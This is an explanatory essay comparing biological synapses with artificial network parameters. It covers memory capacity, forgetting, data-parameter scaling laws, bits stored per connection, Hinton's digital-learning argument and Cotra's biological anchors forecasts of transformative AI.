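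In *Computational principles of biological memory*, Benna and Fusi (2015) modelled each synapse as a chain of interacting variables. The chain behaves like a row of beakers joined by pipes, with each beaker wider than the last and each pipe narrower. The level in the first beaker represents the strength of the synapse. A new memory adds or removes liquid there, and the change slowly spreads down the row. Because liquid can flow both ways, the wider beakers, whose levels change more slowly, push the first one back towards its old level after other memories have disturbed it.

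These designs replace exponential forgetting with a slower decline. In the cascade model, the signal-to-noise ratio falls roughly as √*N*/*t*, which reaches 1 when *t* is √*N*. In Benna and Fusi's model, it falls roughly as √(*N*/*t*), which reaches 1 when *t* is *N*. The table gives the results for ten billion synapses, ignoring constant factors. The last column is based on one new memory a minute, an arbitrary pace Fusi chose for illustration.

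| Synapse | How the memory starts | Memories held grow with | For *N* = 10 billion | At one memory a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, changes readily | Vivid | ln *N* | 23 | 23 minutes |
| Two states, changes rarely | Barely detectable | √*N* | 100,000 | 10 weeks |
| Cascade of hidden states | Vivid | √*N* | 100,000 | 10 weeks |
| Many internal timescales | Vivid | almost *N* | 10 billion | 19,000 years |

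The number of synapses a brain needs depends heavily on the kind of synapse it has. Storing one memory a minute for eighty years adds up to 42 million memories. Holding them all would take about 1.8 quadrillion synapses under the square-root rule, around eleven times as many as the whole neocortex has, but 42 million under the rule in the last row.

*Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* notes that no synapse with a finite range can do better than the last row. Each synapse also needs few hidden variables, because their number grows only with the logarithm of *N*. If each beaker were ten times slower than the one before, eleven beakers would span timescales from one memory to ten billion.

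Nobody has shown that real synapses work this way over such a range. Fusi cites models that need at least three internal variables to reproduce experiments on synapses, far fewer than eleven. Benna and Fusi's design also loses signal if strengthening and weakening are out of balance. All these figures are upper limits, because they apply to an ideal observer who can inspect every synapse, while a neuron receives only the combined effect of its inputs.

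Exponential forgetting doesn't match human memory. According to *Stochastic consolidation of lifelong memory*, the chance of recalling something falls gradually with its age, and people can retrieve some memories that are decades old. Human forgetting often follows a power law, as forgetting in the complex synapses does. This match is weak evidence for any one mechanism, because a mixture of fast and slow simple synapses also gives a power law.

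### Conditions in which simple synapses do well

Barrett and van Rossum measured capacity by the total information stored rather than by how long a memory lasts. In their model, a single neuron receives a stream of patterns and must later distinguish them from new ones. Each pattern it recognises perfectly counts as one bit. Two-state synapses stored up to 0.115 bits each, compared with about 0.11 for continuous synapses of unlimited range.

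That result applies when the neuron has few synapses and about half of its inputs are active in each pattern. The best learning rule then rewrites every synapse for every pattern, so the synapses are full but store only the latest pattern.

If only 0.5% of inputs are active, capacity grows in proportion to the number of synapses until the neuron has around 10,000 of them. Beyond that, quadrupling the synapses only doubles capacity. In the model, a memory's trace still fades by about two thirds after about 33 more patterns. Well-chosen learning rules can therefore keep coarse synapses from wasting capacity, but they don't stop memories from fading.

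The comparison also favors continuous synapses, because they started from zero, stored a fixed list of patterns and stopped. If they had to keep learning, their strengths would have to decay to stay within bounds, and they would lose capacity too.

*Forgetting leads to chaos in attractor networks* (Pereira-Obilinovic, Aljadeff and Brunel, 2021) gives a rough size for the capacity lost to continuous learning. In its network, every connection weakens slightly each time a new memory arrives. At the best rate of decay, the network can recall about the latest 0.18 memories per connection, or 180 if each neuron has 1,000 connections. In a simulation, a network of the same kind that stored a fixed list without decay could still recall its memories at about 0.76 per connection. Continuous learning therefore reduced capacity by a factor of four or more, though this ratio is approximate because the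 two figures come from different settings for the strength of learning.

Barrett and van Rossum make a similar comparison. A Willshaw network, whose two-state synapses store a fixed list of patterns with few active inputs and then stop learning, can hold 0.11 bits per synapse. That is several times more than the two-state synapses in their own model held when learning such patterns continuously.

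Memories also last longer when few neurons are active in each pattern. If 1% of neurons are active and learning changes only the synapses between two active neurons, each memory alters one synapse in 10,000, and forgetting takes about 10,000 times as long. But each memory contains less information and is weaker at first. Fusi doubts that sparse activity is the whole solution, because the active fraction has to shrink as a circuit grows, and patterns that are too sparse generalise badly. *How Dendrites Affect Online Recognition Memory* describes another approach, a model in which capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of dendrites while the synapses stay simple.

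### A fast store and a slow one

Another remedy the brain seems to use is to divide learning between regions. In the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus learns and forgets quickly, while the cortex does both slowly. The hippocampus stores an event at once and later reactivates the same pattern many times, partly during sleep, so that the cortex can learn it gradually.

Replay makes training on a sequence more like training on a shuffled set. In the two-weight example, a learner that had kept a copy of A could alternate it with B and find weights that work for both. A network learning 2s and 3s can do the same with a few saved 0s and 1s.

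Mehta (2018), in *Storing and retrieving long-term memories*, reviews the evidence from HM, a patient whose hippocampus was removed to treat his epilepsy. HM kept memories from before the operation but could barely form new long-term ones. This fits the view that the hippocampus stores memories temporarily and then transfers them to the cortex. Mehta also describes a rival view, in which the cortex holds memories from the start and nothing is transferred. On either view, the cortex would be responsible for keeping old memories.

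The fast store needs few synapses. At one memory a minute, it would have to hold 1,440 memories a day, which takes about 15 million synapses by the formula for two-state synapses that change rarely. That is a negligible share of the brain. The memories would be faint, and a real store would need more synapses to make them vivid, but replay mainly takes time, because the cortex has to practise old material as well as new. Replay also doesn't increase how much the cortex's synapses can hold.

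### Do larger artificial networks forget less?

If size protected against forgetting, a brain might have extra synapses for that reason alone. In 2022 Ramasesh and colleagues found that models pretrained on a large general dataset forget less as they get larger. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports their suggestion that the activity patterns for different tasks overlap less in a larger network. But *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reports that in one earlier study scale helped pretrained models but not models trained from scratch, and that longer training could remove the benefit.

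Spare capacity explains much of this. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a mixture of English and Spanish, then on more Spanish. A model that had seen 20 tokens (words or word-pieces) per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English. One that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter was nearly full and could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. Among models of different sizes that had reached the same error, the larger ones forgot less.

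*A Deafening Silence* (2026) measures forgetting in the Pythia family of models as the increase in error on old text after training on new text. Error rose by 3.1 nats in a model with 160 million parameters, so the probability of the correct next token fell about 22-fold on average. At 12 billion parameters, error rose by 0.1 nats and the probability fell by about 10%. But the largest models had seen much less new text per parameter, and more training brought the forgetting back, so forgetting at scale is described in the study as "deferred rather than absent".

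Larger models don't always forget less, though. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between model size and forgetting after further training for most of the abilities it tested. In *RL's Razor* (2025), larger models began with better general abilities, but when fine-tuned on science questions, they lost as much old ability for each gain on those questions as smaller models did. These tests measure skills such as answering questions, while the Pythia result measures how well models predict old text, and a model can lose a skill without losing much of the knowledge behind it.

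Replay, or practising old material, reduces forgetting more than adding parameters does. Marek and colleagues trained a 2-million-parameter model on four tasks in sequence, including adding numbers and sorting digits. With ordinary training, it forgot each task as it learned the next. It stopped forgetting when it also trained on examples of the old tasks that an earlier copy of itself had generated. In larger tests too, replay reduced forgetting much more than extra parameters did. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that small models lost up to 80% of their earlier progress when they learned a new subject, and that mixing in 1% of the old text reduced this forgetting.

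### Losing the ability to learn

A learner that remembers everything can still lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) cites Dohare and colleagues (2024), who showed that networks gradually lose plasticity as training continues.

Harwani and Zheng asked whether extra parameters make up for the lasting effects of early training. They first trained image networks on either the target task or pictures with random labels, then trained both groups mainly on the target task until performance stopped improving. Small networks that began with random labels never caught up, although they were large enough to learn the task when they began with it. In wide networks, the starting material made almost no difference. The small networks had to reuse units already shaped by the early material, while the wide ones mostly used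 other units.

Language models with 100 million, 500 million and a billion parameters all ended up worse at English if they spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish than if they trained on English throughout. Increasing the size to a billion parameters didn't remove the deficit, but Harwani and Zheng had also increased the training data with model size, so the larger models had no more parameters per training token than the smaller ones.

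Harwani and Zheng reduced the damage by mixing some later material into the early training. They replaced 30% of training steps with batches from a tenth of the English text, without adding any steps. A larger network is therefore one way to reduce the damage from learning in sequence, and a better training order is another. Animals have less access to the second remedy than engineers do because they can't see their future.

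### Language models that keep learning

Language models in late 2026 learn continually in several ways, few of which resemble how a synapse changes as it is used. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods. Developers can continue a model's original training on new text. Raising the learning rate again and mixing in a small amount of old text let models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters learn new material with almost no loss of performance on the old.

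Forgetting is a bigger problem in later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions or solve problems. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which forgetting got worse with size between 1 and 7 billion parameters, the opposite of the pretraining results. Another study found that in some cases of apparent forgetting, the model still has the knowledge but no longer tends to use it for the old task. Training a model on its own outputs, as reinforcement learning does, tends to cause less forgetting. The experiments in *RL's Razor* suggest a reason, since the training steps that changed a model's outputs most also damaged its earlier skills most.

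Other methods update some weights while the model is in use. Many systems now leave the weights unchanged and store new information outside the model, in notes it can read and edit or in libraries of reusable skills. The external store and the weights somewhat resemble a fast-learning hippocampus and a slow-learning cortex, but in a brain the cortex keeps learning from the hippocampus. A system that only reads its notes never moves their contents into its weights, so it avoids overwriting what the weights already store, but the weights learn nothing new.

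### How many synapses the brain pays

In theory, learning continuously could reduce memory capacity by almost any amount. If the brain relied on simple synapses in one large pool, most of its synapses would do little more than slow down forgetting. People's ability to remember events for decades makes that unlikely. At the other extreme, synapses with many timescales would lose almost no capacity as a brain grows, because each synapse has its own protection against forgetting and no extra synapses are needed.

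The best estimate of the constant factor comes from models that compare endless learning with storing a fixed list. In these models, endless learning reduces capacity by a factor of about four or somewhat more. At a factor of four, the 164 trillion synapses of the neocortex hold about as much as 40 trillion would if they could stop learning. The true reduction could perhaps be anywhere from almost none to tenfold, because the models use random patterns. Most new experiences resemble old ones, and a brain that stores only what is new about them needs less room. The reduction also overlaps with the one for low precision, since a limited range of synaptic strengths is one reason memories overwrite each other. Multiplying the two would count part of the loss twice.

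A frozen network does not need this extra capacity while it is in use, but it may have spare capacity anyway. Marek and colleagues put the most efficient use of training computation at 7 to 20 tokens per parameter, a level at which their models still had plenty of unused capacity. Developers who want a small, cheap model train for much longer, up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. The full fourfold saving therefore applies only to networks trained close to capacity, which would also forget the most if they kept learning.

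## How much does each learn from, and how does that change the size it needs?

The number of parameters a network needs also depends on how much data it learns from. Extra parameters can make up for some missing data, and a person encounters far fewer words in a lifetime than a large language model is trained on. Some of the brain's synapses may therefore exist because experience is limited, and a network with more data could do without the equivalent parameters.

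### Trading parameters for data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured the trade by training more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to the results:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

The floor, here called *E*, and the size term work as in the scaling law from the first section. The third term is for data, where *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fitted values as *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

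With half a billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, the size term of the error is about 0.45 and the data term about 0.65. Halving the data raises the data term by 0.14, and the model needs three times as many parameters to reach the same error. With a quarter of the data, it needs about 31 times the original number. With an eighth, the data term rises by more than the whole size term, so no number of parameters is enough.

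Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes about 6*ND* operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in roughly equal proportion, which led to the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this finding with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher, which used about the same computation to train 280 billion parameters on about a fifth as much text.

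The rule minimises only training compute, so developers who want a small model that is cheap to run use far more data per parameter than it recommends. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3 in 2020.

### A lifetime of words

Someone who read 250 words a minute for 80 years, without sleeping, would read about 10 billion words. That much text would call for a network of about half a billion parameters under the rule of thumb, or fewer than 6 million at Llama 3's ratio. The neocortex has about 16,000 synapses for each of those words. The language areas alone have the 3 to 6 trillion synapses estimated earlier, which is 6,000 to 11,000 times the number of parameters under the rule of thumb.

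In 2022, a researcher who estimated that the brain has 10 to 30 trillion effective parameters suggested two explanations for this mismatch. One is that data limits human intelligence, and the brain is oversized because it has to learn as much as it can from very little data. The other is that brains learn more from each experience, and so follow a different scaling law in which data matters less. The researcher considered the second more likely, but thought the brain might also have more synapses than it needs.

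If we take Hoffmann and colleagues' formula at face value, the first reading implies a synapse-to-parameter ratio. A network with 164 trillion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens would reach the same error as one with 2.7 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens, about five times as much text. Each synapse would therefore count as about 1/60,000 of a parameter. The second reading implies no ratio, because the formula wouldn't describe brains.

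### Can size replace missing data?

That calculation applies the formula far outside its original range, because the formula came from models with far more training tokens than parameters. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite case by limiting training to 200 million tokens of web text and varying the model's size and the number of passes through the text.

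With the usual training settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, because it fitted the quirks of its small training set. The team then raised the weight decay, a steady pull of every weight towards zero, to about 30 times its usual strength. Error now fell with every increase in size, up to seven parameters per token, or 140 times the ratio in the rule of thumb. They fitted

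*L*(*N*) = 3.43 + 0.05/*N*^1.02

with *N* in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters, the error is only about 0.035 above the floor of 3.43, so making the model larger still, even without limit, would lower the error by only about 1%.

Extra size can therefore help a learner get more from the same data, so the two readings overlap. But in these networks the benefit had almost run out at seven parameters per token, and the brain's language areas alone have 300 to 600 synapses per word. If brains followed this law, a shortage of words would explain only a small part of their size.

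Kim and colleagues got lower error by splitting the parameters among several 300-million-parameter models, training them separately and averaging their predictions. Three such models together had lower error than the floor for a single model of any size. One 300-million-parameter model, trained to imitate eight of them together, kept 83% of the improvement. So most of the extra parameters were useful only during learning.

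The 2022 researcher argued from evolution that brains are not badly oversized. Small monkeys and humans probably receive similar amounts of sight and sound, yet the visual and auditory areas kept growing through evolution, which would be unlikely if the extra synapses brought almost no benefit. This is reasonable but indirect evidence. Larger-brained animals also tend to live longer, which gives them more data, and they may use the extra cortex for different tasks.

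### What the senses add

Words are a small part of experience. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives the output of the human retina as roughly 10 million bits per second. Over 80 years with 16 waking hours a day, the retina would send about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or 100 bits for every synapse in the neocortex. The 10 billion words contain only about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, at the usual estimate of one bit per letter.

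Most of what the eye sends is repetition, though, since one moment's view is much like the next. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that very little of it ends up in the brain's wiring. They give the example of an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens could tilt their heads, so they saw lines within about 20 degrees of vertical instead of lines at every angle. Even if their brains adapted perfectly, narrowing 180 degrees to 40 takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. They add that such statistics are the same everywhere in the visual field, so the brain doesn't have to learn them separately for each position.

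This argument probably underestimates visual learning. It covers simple properties such as the angles of edges, whereas recognising a dog or a chair depends on combinations of many features. ResNet-50 learns 25 million weights from examples to sort photographs into a thousand categories. A person who saw only one distinct view per waking second would see 1.7 billion in 80 years, over a thousand times the number of photographs in ImageNet. The case that brains are oversized because they get too little data is therefore much weaker for vision than for language.

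### Choosing what to learn from

People also choose much of their experience. Suppose a learner wants to find a material's melting point, which is somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If it can choose the temperature of each test, it can halve the remaining range every time and find the melting point to within a degree in 10 tests. If the temperatures are random, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests. A learner that picks its own examples could therefore have a very different scaling law from one that reads whatever comes next.

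Most artificial networks are at a disadvantage in what they learn from. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* describes them as passive consumers of data, without bodies. At a 2023 panel on intelligence research (CBMM, 2023), the Caltech computer scientist Pietro Perona said that machines would have to run experiments to understand causes, since passive data only contains correlations. The gap has narrowed since then, and Van Duijn and colleagues' textbook is largely about language models that act, observe the results and adjust what they do next.

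Choice probably matters less for a child's first language than for handling objects, because other people decide most of what the child hears.

### Training that evolution did

Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that a newborn brain isn't blank, so comparing it with artificial networks on one lifetime's experience alone may be unfair. One network for answering questions about images trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child who asked one question per second would need almost four months without sleep to match that. Many animals have even less time to learn. A colt walks within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice build their own species' kind of burrow even when mothers of another species raise them.

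Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from evolution, which he treats as a slow outer loop of training around the learning within each life. If so, training a network from scratch would have to repeat some of what evolution did, as well as the learning a child does.

However, evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, so it holds at most about 6 billion bits. In a brain of 100 billion neurons, identifying the neuron that a connection leads to takes about 37 bits, because log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37. A list of 100 trillion connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* has room to list all of its roughly 7,000 connections, but the human genome has to encode rules for growing a brain instead.

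The whole genome holds as many bits as 375 million 16-bit weights, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain, so evolution can't have passed on anything like a trained set of weights for the cortex. But a short rule can greatly reduce the data needed for learning. For example, using the same filter at every position in an image takes only a few lines of code and lets the filter learn from the whole image at once. Evolution may have found many such rules, which would improve a brain's scaling law without giving it any particular knowledge.

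If a small set of rules generates most of the connections a baby is born with, many of those connections must follow repeated patterns. A neural network could store each pattern once and reuse it, so it would need fewer parameters than the brain has synapses.

### Training on as many words as a child hears

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from roughly as many words as a child encounters growing up. Entrants train on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). The largest language models train on trillions. By the rule of thumb, 100 million words would suit a model with about 5 million parameters.

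*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) reports on the challenge's first round. The best entries used an improved version of an existing design and scored higher on the challenge's benchmarks than models trained on trillions of words. Many entries tried to imitate childhood by ordering the training text, for instance from simple to complex, but this mostly helped little.

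These results come largely from grammar tests, and grammar may be the easiest part of a language to learn from little text. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates how much information an English-speaking adult has to learn about the language.

| Part of the language | Best estimate in bits |
|---|---|
| Word meanings | 12,000,000 |
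| The sounds of each word | 400,000 |
| How common each word is | 80,000 |
| The sounds of the language | 750 |
| Grammar | 697 |

They estimated the information in word meanings by treating each of 40,000 words as a region in a 300-dimensional space and assuming that learning a word takes about one bit per dimension. Their estimate of the total ranges from 0.8 to 41 million bits, but grammar is a tiny part of it at either end. A model that has learned grammar from 100 million words may therefore still lack nearly all of the information a child acquires. Children also see and touch many of the things that words refer to, which a model trained only on text can't do.

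Better training methods have also reduced the amount of text that models need. Kim and colleagues found that a group of models trained repeatedly on the same 4 billion tokens did better than a single model trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion. They also gave some of their models extra training on mathematical text. Language models therefore need more text than children partly because developers designed their training methods when text was plentiful.

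### Knowledge per connection

If brains have many synapses and little data, each synapse should hold very little. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much people remember using memory tests rather than synapse counts. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words and music, then took a test minutes to days later. Multiple-choice questions could detect even vague memories, and a comparison group who had never seen the material showed how many answers people could guess. Landauer converted the difference between the groups into bits, divided it by study time, and got about 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

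Zheng and Meister estimate a higher upper limit by a different method. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or 10 letters a second, and English text carries about one bit per letter, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. They found similar rates in other activities, such as 12 for memorising a Rubik's cube and 18 for a pack of cards. A person who absorbed information at the card champion's rate, day and night for 100 years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses can store 50,000 gigabytes, at 5 bits per synapse.

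Other researchers contest the figure of 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure measures how quickly people settle the outcome of a task, such as which letter to type. It excludes variation that doesn't change the outcome, such as how hard the typist presses the key. Landauer likewise didn't measure what people retain when they learn to ride a bicycle. Mollica and Piantadosi mention a detailed critique of Landauer's work, to which he replied.

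Researchers can directly measure how much a language model can memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings. These contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict a string better than chance only if it has memorised it. They increased the number of strings until the amount each model memorised stopped growing. This limit rose in proportion to the model's size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

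| What researchers estimated | Bits per connection |
|---|---|
| A person's lifetime memories, at Landauer's rate | 0.000006 |
| The most a person could absorb in 100 years, from Zheng and Meister | 0.0002 |
| Random strings in a language model, from Morris and colleagues | 3.6 |
| Facts in a language model after 1,000 repetitions, from *Physics of Language Models* (2024) | 2 |
| Random labels in a small language model, from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) | 0.8 |

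The first two rows use the neocortex's 164 trillion synapses as the divisor. The lowest figure for a language model is about 4,000 times the highest for a person.

The two halves of the table measure different things, however. The figures for models are capacities, which researchers found by supplying data until the model was full. The figures for people are estimates of how much information has gone in. A synapse can hold 4 to 5 bits, about as much as a parameter. To fill 164 trillion synapses at 3.6 bits each, a person would have to store 350,000 bits every waking second for 80 years, or about 3.5% of everything the retina sends. Nothing in the memory experiments suggests that people store information that fast. The brain's low score is therefore better evidence that little information goes into it than that synapses are bad at storing it.

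### Hinton's argument for digital networks

Hinton has combined several of these differences into an argument that digital networks are a better kind of learner than brains. He makes it in the abstract of his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* He was still giving the lecture in June 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page.

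A digital computer uses a lot of energy to make each operation come out exactly the same on every machine. This lets the same weights work on any machine, so what a network has learned can survive the loss of its hardware. An analog machine could use far less energy by doing arithmetic with currents and voltages, but the results would depend on the quirks of its particular parts. Hinton calls such a machine mortal because what it has learned is useful only on that hardware and is lost with it. He thinks the brain is this kind of machine.

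The two-weight network from the first section shows why the weights can't be copied to other hardware. Suppose an analog chip has flaws that multiply its two weights by 1.1 and 0.9. Training on that chip could produce weights of 1 and 2.53, which turn an input of 2 into the right answer, 5. On a second chip, whose flaws multiply the weights by 0.8 and 0.7, the same weights give 2.83. An engineer could measure and correct two flaws, but the analog machine saves energy because nobody has to know its flaws. Brains have the further problem that a neuron in one person has no exact counterpart in another.

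An analog learner therefore has to pass on its knowledge by teaching, in which the student learns to imitate the teacher's outputs. Hinton calls this slow and painful. People speak at about 39 bits per second across 17 languages, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*

Digital copies of a neural network can share their learning directly. Each copy computes weight changes from different data, and then every copy applies the average of all the changes. In the interview excerpt *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, from CEOInterviews, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time. Conveying that many bits by speech would take about 800 years.

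The example of forgetting from the previous section shows how averaging works. Weights of 0 and 2 get both of its examples right, but a copy that sees only A ends with 1 and 1, and one that sees only B stays at 0 and 0. If the copies average their changes after every small step, both end at 0 and 2. They have to share changes during training, because averaging only at the end would give weights of 0.5 and 0.5, which get both examples wrong.

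Hinton concludes that sharing is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He also says that backpropagation scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. At the CBMM panel, he said that digital networks "can pack a lot more knowledge into a lot fewer weights". He thought they were probably a better form of intelligence, but one that couldn't have evolved because it uses too much energy.

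### Many facts or few examples

Under the rule of thumb, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, which would take one person about 150,000 years to read. Copies of the model that pool what they learn can cover that much text in months, so developers can use the capacity of a very large network. A brain can't pool experience this way, which largely explains why it has so much unused capacity.

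Digital networks do store more knowledge in total with fewer weights, but that doesn't show that they learn better from the same data. At Landauer's rate of 2 bits per second, a person reading 250 words a minute keeps about half a bit per word. A model with 20 tokens per parameter and a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter can keep at most 0.18 bits per token. Llama 3 8B can keep at most 0.002, because it was trained on far more text than it has room for. Landauer's rate probably overstates what people keep in the long run, since his subjects took their tests within days and would have forgotten more later. But the models' figures are upper limits, and the models in *Physics of Language Models* needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach 2 bits per parameter, so people probably still keep more from a single reading.

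At the CBMM panel, Hinton argued that people learn quickly because they already know a lot, and that a digital network can have equally rich prior knowledge. He said that researchers used to compare a student at MIT with a network that started from nothing. If they instead compare the student with a trained large language model on a task new to both, he said, the gap in the number of examples needed is much smaller.

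This is a good argument that learning quickly doesn't require a brain, but it leaves open how much data each learner needs to acquire its prior knowledge. A language model gets that knowledge from trillions of words, while a person gets it from a genome of less than a gigabyte and some years of experience. When a language model learns a new task quickly, it also usually does so from examples in its input while its weights are frozen, so this isn't evidence that gradient descent learns efficiently from few examples.

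The two abilities affect the size a network needs in different ways. The number of parameters needed to store facts grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, after 100 passes through it. One person's memories would need far fewer. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a network could hold Landauer's billion bits, or Zheng and Meister's 30 billion, in roughly 300 million to 15 billion parameters.

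Learning what one person knows from one lifetime's experience might take a much larger network than storing it. Kim and colleagues found that a group of models learned more from limited text than a single model the same size as each member, and that a network an eighth the size of the group could then keep most of the gain. Brain size is a poor guide to how many parameters a network needs to hold one person's knowledge if the network can learn from other sources or copy what another network has learned.

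## Have estimates of AI's needs based on the brain held up?

Forecasters have long used the brain to predict when AI will match people, usually relying more on its speed than on its number of synapses. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used a study of the retina to estimate that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and strong AI to arrive at around the same time. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that strong AI had not arrived by then, although the hardware had.

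Moravec's figure covered only the computation needed to run a mind. Training one takes far more, because the computer has to process an enormous number of examples.

### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), which roughly means AI that could raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, which published Carlsmith's review.

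Cotra asked how many FLOP it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms. Nobody could calculate this directly, so she chose six starting points from biology, which she called anchors. She adjusted each one and gave it a probability of being the best guide.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computation one brain does in 32 years | 10²⁸ | 5% |
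| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's speed, with one parameter per byte of DNA | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback after hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animals' nervous systems since neurons first evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

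The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's total would be too little.

Cotra's simplest estimate, the lifetime anchor, multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, based on Carlsmith's calculation, by a billion seconds to get 10²⁴ FLOP. She then raised this a thousandfold, mainly because networks need much more experience than people do. By her estimate, GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. She also reasoned that companies would already have trained a transformative model if it were cheap, so she lowered the probability of low totals. This moved the median up to 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 10,000 times the figure that came from the brain.

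For the neural-network anchors, Cotra assumed that the model would need ten times the brain's speed, or 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of thinking at human pace. Networks usually do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she expected a model working at human pace to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. Together, these figures imply between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She settled on about 300 trillion, which is close to the number of synapses in a brain, though she derived it from the brain's speed.

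She then estimated the training cost as

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

where *F* is the FLOP per second of thought, *P* is the number of parameters, and *KP*^α is the number of training examples the model needs, with α around 0.8. *H* is the horizon, or how many seconds of thinking the model does for each example before it gets useful feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once. A model that has to learn how to pick up a new profession might get it only after months.

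Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and it accounts for the ten-million-fold gap between the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the short-horizon total equals about 32 million years of thinking, and the long-horizon total about 300 trillion years.

The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and the long horizon but cuts the model to 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through small genomes that build large brains, and engineers might do something similar. Cotra was sceptical because each parameter would have to do millions of operations at every step. Mice also have as much DNA as people, so she calculated that if genome size set the cost, a model able to learn new video games quickly would have cost about $2 million to train in 2020, when nobody had such a model.

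To estimate the computation done by evolution, Cotra assumed that our typical ancestor had a nervous system like a tiny worm's, running at 10,000 FLOP/s, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, they would have done 10⁴¹ FLOP. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt started instead from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and the computation a body gets from each unit of energy. Their upper limit was 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's figure.

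Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of computer prices, spending and better algorithms. In *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### The twenty-watt objection

Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach. Chips and brains use energy so differently, he wrote, that nobody expects AI to arrive once computers can draw the brain's roughly 20 watts. He thinks the brain's FLOP figure is no better a guide, because chips and brains also use computation differently.

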